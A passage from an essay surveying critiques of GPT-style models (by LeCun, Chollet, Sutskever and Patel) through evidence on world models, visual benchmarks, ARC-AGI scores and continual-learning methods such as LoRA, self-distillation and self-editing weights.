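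A correct map is also a fairly modest world model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a distinction between a map, which shows how things are arranged; an orrery, which shows how they move; and a simulator, which follows the laws that make them move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers then gave it a few examples of the force acting on a planet and had it predict the remaining forces, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The network was an orrery but not a simulator, so it could predict the paths of familiar planets very well and still be useless for answering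 a question about forces.

LeCun has since helped produce some of the best evidence that text contains more information about the world than it seems to. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that under ideal conditions, separate networks trained on text and on images will learn the same representation of the world, up to a rotation. The main condition is that each network learns by matching two observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. To compare real networks, they took 1,024 images with matching texts and found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to an image network and a text network. Their text network, which had 109 million weights, shared 18.4% of its neighbours with the image network. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large, shared 15.4%. Chance would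 give about 1%.

Balestriero and LeCun take this as evidence that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to learn about the world. That seems fair, but the winning network also learned only from text, so the result counts against the claim that text lacks the necessary information. Its training text came from images on the web, which might have made the task easier. But in *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a network of the same size trained on Wikipedia also matched images better than every language model tested, the largest with 284 billion weights. All the scores are still low. Even the best text network in the first study agreed with the image network on fewer than two neighbours out of ten.

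### Adding pictures and video to the same methods

The simplest reply to LeCun is to train GPT-style models on sensory data too, which is already common. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes training collections that mix text, images and video. LeCun thinks this won't work because a language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict exactly what will come into view, so its best prediction for each pixel is an average of the possibilities, which makes the image blurry. "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world," he said in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He prefers networks that predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore unpredictable details.

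There is good evidence that sight is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the top five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

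That percentage is hard to interpret because about 58% of the questions include an image. Questions with images would therefore account for a large share of the errors even if models read images perfectly and failed at random. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test can't show how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, answering 91% of the 136 starting questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on the full set.

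On the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%), while the models did the reverse. Extra reasoning hardly improved the models' vision scores. When Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures but only from 67% to 70% on vision. This is probably because the extra reasoning is in words, which can't restore a detail that the model missed when it first processed the image.

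Other tests show a similar weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual puzzles and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failing to infer facts from the picture, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 16% of 2,876 basic visual questions on every attempt, and 62% of the questions about counting.

But these weaknesses are shrinking quickly without the change of method that LeCun recommends. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right for 74% of the groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, did so for 90%. Claude Fable went from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The questions in *FlowBench* (2026) are about where objects are relative to one another after something in a scene has moved. On relations such as "closer to", GPT-6 Astra answered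 94% of the questions correctly and people answered 87%, though the model and the people were given different subsets of the questions. People often gave the answer that had been right before the movement. The models had no special components for three-dimensional space, so at least some spatial skill can come from the usual training.

### Whether watching is enough

By October 2026, LeCun was putting less weight on the type of data. In Seoul, he said that language models learn effectively from text, images and video but still lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). This fits his definition of a world model as one that predicts the outcome of an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the system. The objection about cause and effect is also better than the one about data type, because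 even unlimited passive observation is not guaranteed to overcome it.

The house with the thermostat, which loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, shows why. Suppose a model watches the heater and the thermometers for ten winters. When it is 10 °C outside, the heater supplies 1 kilowatt; at 0 °C it supplies 2, and at −10 °C it supplies 3. The room is always at 20 °C. Two explanations fit every hour of the recording:

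A: room temperature = outdoor temperature + heater output / 100 watts

B: room temperature = 20 °C, whatever the heater does

If someone turns the heater off on a 0 °C day, A predicts that the room will cool to 0 °C, and B predicts that it will stay at 20 °C. Another ten winters of video would not help the model choose between them. The heater's output never varies with the room's temperature, so a learner that looks only for correlations might well prefer B, which is wrong.

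Statisticians know when observation is enough. If z stands for everything that affects both the action x and the result y, then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z)

The left side is the probability of y when someone sets x deliberately. The learner can estimate everything on the right by watching, provided that it can observe z and that each x sometimes occurs with each z. The heater data doesn't meet the last condition. The heater always supplies 2 kilowatts when it is 0 °C outside, so the recording never shows what a cold day is like without heating. A single power cut would be enough to show this, because it would turn the heater off for a reason unrelated to the weather.

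A learner can therefore get causal knowledge by watching, if the right experiments happen to occur naturally, or by reading about experiments that people ran. Home-repair forums are full of posts from people whose boilers failed in January, and instruction manuals and laboratory reports mostly describe what happens when someone does something. In this respect, text may be a better source than raw video, because people tend to write down interventions and their results. But text isn't always reliable, as the case of the hidden laboratory result showed.

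Some people argue that understanding requires a body. They reason that understanding a thing means knowing how it would respond to one's actions, that a learner can find this out only by acting, and that acting takes a body. The second step is weak, because people can know what a live wire does without touching one. Some actions also don't require a body. A coding agent can learn what a line of a program does by changing it and running the program again. Children born with very little movement in their limbs also learn to speak and reason, although they can still choose where to look and ask other people to do things for them.

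Choosing where to look is a kind of action, and models have been bad at it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to follow a line or count separate regions. Three people averaged 96%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 11%, and Claude Fable 5 got 4%. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and scores may rise, as they have quickly on other visual tests. But a model that takes in an image once and then reasons about it in words may do badly because it doesn't look again, and more pictures in the training data would not fix that.

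A model must act to learn something nobody has yet tested, such as the viscosity of a new lubricant. If it has read thousands of accounts of failed boilers, it can predict what will happen in an ordinary house when the boiler fails. But to find out how long an unusual building with thick stone walls takes to cool, it may have to turn off the heating and measure the temperature. It can do this through a connection to the switch and a thermometer, without needing arms.

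## The argument that these models learn too slowly and fail on new problems

A model with access to a heating switch and a thermometer could measure how fast an unusual building cools. One model might need a single cold night to learn this, and another might need a hundred. François Chollet thinks intelligence lies in this difference. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes having a skill from acquiring it efficiently. Developers can reach almost any score on a known task by writing enough rules by hand or collecting enough training data, so Chollet treats a high score as evidence of their effort that may reveal little about the system's intelligence.

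Without its weighting terms, the paper's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the practice problems already required. Prior knowledge is the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Suppose two programs with no built-in knowledge of cards learn a new card game equally well, one from 50 varied games and the other from 5 million. By Chollet's measure, the program that learned from 50 games is much more intelligent.

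Chollet's distinction also implies that if a system got its skills from huge amounts of data, it should do badly on problems unlike that data, even when people find those problems easy. This prediction matters however intelligence is defined.

### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet built a test of this prediction, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from a few example pairs. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple shapes, so that people and machines start with roughly equal prior knowledge.

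Willison (2024) describes one such puzzle on his weblog. The left grid contains some single blue squares and some larger rectangles. In the right grid, a blue line joins the single squares, and the rectangles in its path have turned blue. Because the rectangles that the line misses keep their colour, a solver can guess that the line recolours only those it crosses. The solver checks this rule against the other pairs of grids, then applies it to a new grid that has no partner, drawing lines between the blue squares and recolouring the rectangles they cross. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

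### How the models caught up on puzzles

For five years the results supported Chollet. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Even GPT-4.5, a far larger model, reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. This is good evidence against the strongest claim for GPT-style methods, that more pretraining alone will produce the missing abilities. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

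By then one kind of GPT-style model, the reasoning model, had already done much better. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase", as Willison quotes him, and said that no GPT-family model had adapted to new tasks in this way before. The result was less impressive by his own measure, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles and the extra computing power raised its score by only 12 percentage points. Still, o3 started from ordinary pretraining. Chollet could still argue that pretraining alone was not enough, but not that models built on it would always fail.

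ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. People could solve all of them, though the average tester solved only about 60%. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025 a start-up called Poetiq added its own software to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on secret puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

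These systems had to run offline on limited hardware. The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open Chinese model, four graphics processors and twelve hours. Several copies of the model write small candidate programs to transform the puzzle grids, run them, and revise the ones that fail. The computation needed to solve a new puzzle is therefore no longer much of an objection, although the underlying model still had to be trained on a vast amount of text first.

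### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe what a player gets: a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal. The player has to act to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number that people took on their first try. At launch, the formula for a player slower than people was

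level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, so a model that tries everything scores almost nothing. The test comes close to measuring what Chollet cares about, but the squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret. A total of 7.8% could mean that a model finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people, or that it finished hardly any levels.

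People can solve every game, but not everyone who tries a game finishes it. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, paid about 500 members of the public to play. Ten people tried each game, and between two and eight of them finished it.

The best model at launch scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the models' written reasoning to find out why. Most often, a model correctly noticed that an action rotated an object but built a false account of the game around that fact. By July the best score was still 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this figure "scandalous" for a model so strong in mathematics. Chollet's argument predicts this combination of mathematical strength and a low score.

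Part of the failure came from the testing software. In the standard setup, a model can pass notes to itself from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long sessions. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

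Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any weights. Their software makes a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen so far, and plan its moves inside the program. With two of Anthropic's models, the software scored 99% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because they replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. But the result suggests that models that seemed unable to learn the games had much of the necessary ability and weren't using it.

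OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then nearly completed the secret games in September. The table compares its results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with Sol's earlier result and the December figures that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
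| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those scores come from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

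The standard setup gives every model the same interface, so it is better for comparing models with each other. The other setup is better for comparing a model with people because it lets the model remember what it was thinking from one move to the next, as people do. It adds no information about any particular game. Astra scored 96.7% in that setup even with its reasoning turned off, according to Constantin. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize saw it turn unfamiliar games into short lists of logical rules in its own shorthand. A GPT-style model therefore learned more efficiently than a typical person on a test that Chollet's foundation designed to measure how efficiently a system learns.

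### Whether practice can buy quick learning

Chollet could answer that the score counts only what happens inside a game and ignores earlier practice, which his formula would add to the denominator. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games secret so that models can't memorise them, but a company can still train a model on thousands of its own games in the same style. Chollet explains models' success on ARC-AGI-2 in much the same way. According to Summify's machine-written summary of one of his interviews, he attributes it to agents that had gone through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

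If that also happened with the games, Astra is less intelligent by his formula than its score suggests. But anyone who makes this defence concedes a good deal, because the secret games have their own rules and the model still had to discover them. If practice on many games produces a system that learns the next one faster than most people, then developers can use data to produce quick learning. It is still unclear how far this ability extends beyond games. A model might learn any turn-based game on a grid within minutes and be slow to learn the work in a laboratory or a sales job.

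Chollet has changed his views in response to new results, though some coverage suggests otherwise. In October 2026 TechRadar ran his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" as its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He said this to Patel in 2024, before o3, complaining that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing and had drawn attention away from alternatives to language models. He still thinks large-scale pretraining has "plateaued on true generalization", as he wrote in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*. His own laboratory works on program synthesis, which searches for short programs that explain the data, in the hope of learning from far fewer examples. But Summify reports that he now expects AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7.

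ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Low scores at launch would not be surprising, since the designers choose tasks that current models fail, so the time models take to catch up is more informative. They took about five years to catch up on ARC-AGI-1, but passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within nine months and the median player on ARC-AGI-3 within six.

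### A child's words and a model's text

Sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, can be compared more directly. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, sets a limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. LeCun estimates that a large model's training text contains 30 trillion tokens. That is about 22 trillion words, or roughly 220,000 times the BabyLM limit.

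That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model also learns dozens of languages and a great deal of law and chemistry that the child does not. Models trained within the BabyLM limit pick up much of English grammar, so most of the extra text must go towards other knowledge. The child also learns by seeing and handling things.

It is fairer to compare models and people on the same task. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde spent an hour and a half training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CompressARC, one of the winners of the 2025 paper prizes, trains from scratch on each puzzle with no other data, and ARC Prize puts its score on ARC-AGI-1 at 20% to 34%. In the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored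 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Neural networks can evidently learn something from very little data, but they are still well behind people, most of whom have never practised such puzzles.

In a conversation with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever made the broader claim that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever offered this as an explanation for why models that excel in tests make odd mistakes in use. For example, a coding model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

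The comparison with students concerns both how much data a model needs and how well its skills carry over to new problems. A model could need a great many examples and still learn a skill that carries over well, but Sutskever argues that too often the skill does not. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, since Astra's skill carried over to games it had not seen. It is weaker evidence about programming, because a large project has far more unstated requirements than a game with a few rules.

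### The reply that evolution did the pretraining

A common reply to comparisons between models and children is that evolution had already shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining should be compared to evolution, and what a model learns within a session should be compared to what a child learns while growing up.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each can carry 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes, much of which has no known function. The weights of Qwen2.5-72B take up 144 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. The genome has no room for an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, so it must supply mainly a way of learning, along with some basic expectations about things like objects, space and other people.

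Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and walking. He doubted that it could explain mathematics or programming, which are much too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. He also noted that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Driving is a poor example because it relies on eyesight and a sense of movement that evolved long ago, so algebra supports his point better. People do seem to have a way of learning that works well far outside the conditions in which it evolved.

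The reply explains why humans learn efficiently but doesn't remove the gap between humans and machines. If evolution produced an efficient learner, machines need another source for that efficiency, and pretraining might or might not provide it. ARC-AGI-3 is a suitable test because humans and models can both use all their prior knowledge and abilities, while the score counts only what they do in the new game. Since September, the results have favoured the view that pretraining and later training can substitute for evolution, at least for short games.

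### The reply that one training run serves every copy

Another reply is that models do learn inefficiently, but that this doesn't matter because even a very inefficient learner may be economical. Educating a person takes about 20 years, and nobody can copy the result. A trained model can be copied, so if training costs $1 billion and the model serves 100 million users, the training costs $10 per user.

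This reply is right for skills that many people want and that leave plenty of records, but it fails where the data don't exist. Suppose a person can learn to recognise a type of fault from 20 examples, and a model needs 20,000. A company can collect 20,000 examples of invoice errors. But if a particular turbine design has failed only 60 times, an engineer can learn from those failures and the model can't, however much money its developer has, unless someone builds a good simulator of the turbine. The reply also works less well when the facts change faster than developers retrain their models, which raises the separate problem of learning during use.

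### Strong where practice is cheap

If Chollet and Sutskever are right, models should be strong wherever there is plenty of data or a program can check their practice attempts, and weak elsewhere. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. The famous proofs were in mathematics, where a computer can check every line. According to Summify, Chollet explains the success of coding agents the same way, saying that test suites provide a reliable reward, so success need not mean that the models have become better at handling new problems.

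Tests on ordinary work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. These results agree with the prediction but don't establish why the models fell short, since a model can also fail at work because it lacks background that every employee has, or because nobody told it what a good result looks like.

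The unfamiliar games are the clearest exception. The models had no data on the secret games, and in Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, no weights changed in response to the test games. Its agents guessed at the rules, tried a few moves, and saved to a file the guesses that those moves had not ruled out. They could rely on the game to respond to every move immediately and always in the same way, which few workplaces do.

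## The argument that a model with fixed weights cannot learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people are useful mainly because they improve on the job, and that GPT-style models don't. After six months, most new employees know a great deal about what their employer wants, even though feedback at work is slow and patchy. Patel made the argument in a June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than a hundred hours on tools to help produce his show. He rated the models five out of ten at tidying transcripts and picking out clips, but they never got better with practice, so he still hired people for the work.

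Patel's example is learning the saxophone. A child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. He contrasts this with a teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, so that the next pupil has to read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no set of notes would be good enough. He used the example again in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, with an endless queue of beginners who write the notes themselves. He argues that the next beginner will not play well at the first try, however long the queue, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

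The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights of a GPT-style model stay fixed in use, so only notes and files pass from one session to the next.
2. Notes cannot carry some of the skills that people get from practice.
3. Whole jobs need skills of that kind.
4. A model with fixed weights therefore cannot do whole jobs as well as people can.

The first premise is true of nearly all models, although Cursor's Composer is an exception. The second is plainly true of the saxophone, because reading doesn't train anyone's lips and fingers. But a language model that has read most of the internet is less like a beginner than a professional who joins an unfamiliar band each night and gets notes from the previous night's saxophonist. Notes on the keys, the tempos and the singer's habits would help a great deal, though much less if the band played a kind of music the professional had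 never learned.

So the argument depends mostly on the third premise, and on how much of a typical job resembles a new kind of music. Patel's evidence is largely his own experience with editing. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that most useful tasks had other obstacles. In mid-2025 models could not match a software engineer given three hours, usually because they got confused or worked badly as agents. Those obstacles have shrunk as time horizons have grown, so the inability to learn on the job may now be a larger share of what limits models.

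### Why more training overwrites old skills

The obvious remedy is to go on training the model on each day's work. The trouble is that the new training changes weights that the old skills depend on. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose a decorating firm uses one to estimate how long a job will take:

hours = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if there is a wall to paint, and x₂ is 1 if the job needs scaffolding. After each job, training adjusts both weights:

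change in weight = η × (actual hours − estimate) × input

The step size η sets how far the weights move. At first, every job is a wall with scaffolding and takes 10 hours. Starting from zero, the two weights rise together until each is 5. Then the firm gets only jobs without scaffolding, which take 9 hours. Since x₂ is now 0, training changes only a.

| | a | b | Estimate with scaffolding (actual: 10) | Estimate without (actual: 9) |
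|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first kind of job | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After the second kind | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| After training on a mixture | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The network now overestimates the old jobs by four hours, even though there are weights that suit both kinds. Training on the new jobs alone doesn't find those weights, because it no longer corrects errors on the old jobs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from January 2026, they first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still suffer from it.

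The last row of the table shows the usual protection, mixing old examples in with the new ones. This works, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again.

Test scores can also make the damage look worse than it is. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt can restore an ability a language model seems to have lost, and that brief training on a few old examples can sometimes do the same. In those cases the knowledge is still in the weights, but the model has stopped using it. The decorating network can't retain unused knowledge this way, because it has only two weights.

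There is also a practical obstacle to updating a model in use. A released model's benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification, rather than paying for processor time, is the main obstacle.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained the same network on a long series of ImageNet tasks, one after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart.

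An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The error rate roughly doubled, and by the end the network did no better than a linear one, which can only add up weighted inputs. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, because each score measures how well the network learned the task it had just trained on.

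The remedy is a small change to backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust each weight. A network starts with random weights, and Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, says that training gradually uses up the variety they provide. The modified algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring that variety by resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. In the experiments, only methods that kept adding variety in this way preserved the ability to learn indefinitely. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* concludes that the problem is not inherent in neural networks. The experiments used image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents, so it is hard to tell how soon a large language model would develop the problem.

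Sutton told Training Data in 2026 that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" too. He would give every weight its own step size and have the network learn the step sizes along with everything else. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Common training algorithms already adjust the step size for each weight, but *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) notes that these algorithms do so by a rule of thumb.

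Separate step sizes alone would not be enough for the decorating network. The new jobs use only the weight a, so the network must either change a and forget the old jobs, or keep a and learn nothing from the new ones. It needs a third input, equal to 1 when a job has no scaffolding, with a weight c that starts at zero. If a hardly moves and c moves freely, training on the new jobs brings c to 4. The network then correctly estimates 5 + 5 = 10 hours with scaffolding and 5 + 4 = 9 without. This is why Sutton's solution also includes continual backpropagation, which keeps generating new units at random so that training can determine which are useful.

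Javed, his co-founder, says nobody could add this cure to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the start. They hope to have far better continual learning within a couple of years. Nobody has yet trained a large model this way, so "totally curable" is still a prediction.

### Notes and long contexts

The most common workaround is to save notes, as chatbots with memory files do. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates how long a model could do this before running out of room. Suppose a model can read 1 million tokens at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If 1,000 tokens a day is enough for all ten tasks, the space lasts 500 days. Longer documentation can stay on disk until the model needs it.

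The post blames today's mediocre results on the models' poor note-taking, and suggests training them to do it better:

reward = average score of later sessions that use the notes − penalty for the notes' length

Most of the later sessions would involve similar work, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The proposal is untested, but it relies on a kind of reinforcement learning that companies already use.

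Tests of notes have given mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. Each came with 500 training examples. The measure of forgetting was

backward transfer = average of (accuracy at the end − accuracy just after learning the task)

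over all the tasks except the last. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Notes can evidently suffer from forgetting too, at least when a single text has to serve every task. A separate file for each task would avoid some of this.

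Notes did better in another of the study's tests, in which an agent worked in an app that its own earlier actions had changed. An agent that kept a playbook of lessons beat the same model without one, however long the chain of tasks was. So did a model whose weights were trained on its experience. Both still succeeded less often as the chain got longer.

*Continual Learning Bench* comes closer to real jobs. Its tasks cover six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each series share something hidden, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, so only a system that remembers earlier tasks can improve. The agents often read too much into what they had just seen. Snorkel AI's July 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark ranked 12 systems. The best, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simply kept the record of earlier tasks in the model's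 context, scored 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.185 and cost about a quarter more. The models are older than the present leaders, but the result suggests that elaborate software for managing memory was not yet adding much.

### Small additions and self-made lessons

A cautious way to change the weights is to freeze the original ones and train a small addition. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a layer's table of weights W with

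W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B and A only eight columns and eight rows wide, they hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The training signal is the same as in ordinary training, and removing the addition brings back the original model exactly. Transformer reports that an addition takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The method suits modest adjustments better than large new skills.

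Other methods have the model generate its own training data. SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, has a model write training examples from new material and then updates the weights on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for examples that improve its performance after the update, so somebody still has to supply a test of that performance.

Self-distillation is a related method. A model usually does better with a worked example in its prompt, so self-distillation trains it to respond the same way without the example. This moves what the model gains from the example into its weights. The version in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also trained the model to stay close to its own earlier behaviour. It was the only one of the eight methods to finish all three tasks at or above its starting level.

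That stability was a disadvantage when facts changed. The same study tested facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, where the model had to replace outdated information without altering the rest. Self-distillation did poorly, probably because keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour preserves old mistakes as well as old skills. Reinforcement learning adapted best to the new facts, but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A worker needs to both retain skills and update facts, and none of the methods was best at both.

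Learning during use is also difficult because an agent usually gets only one attempt at each real situation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On one adversarial task, these weight updates carried over better to later situations than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. This is some evidence for Patel's second premise, though it comes from only one task.

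The hardest part may be deciding what a person's feedback means. If a user replies "shorter, please", the model could conclude that this user likes short answers, that everyone does, or that this one email was too long. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single reply may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or for no lasting change. A wrong guess does little harm within a session, but if the weights are updated to reflect it, the model will repeat the mistake in every later session.

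### Models that update themselves

Google researchers have built networks whose weights change as they process text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, explains two of their designs. Titans, from late 2024, has a memory module that predicts one internal description of the text from another. A large error counts as a surprise and causes a larger update. After further training for the task, a Titans model was more than 90% accurate on questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The largest version had only 760 million weights.

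Nested Learning, published in 2025, extends this to much more of the network. Its model, Hope, contains blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast ones can learn new material while slow ones preserve the old. In one experiment, the researchers put such blocks into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and had it learn to translate two languages with few speakers, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability to translate the first language when it learned the second. With blocks that updated at three speeds, it translated nearly as well as when it had learned only one language.

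Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He noted that people still prepare the data, whereas a worker has to find out what the problem is. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the method was enough. Surprise also seems a poor guide to what matters in a job, since a misspelt name may be very surprising but unimportant, and a manager's mild preference may matter without being surprising.

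The most direct approach so far has no training algorithm. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems. In each session, the model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on other problems that the model had not been able to use.

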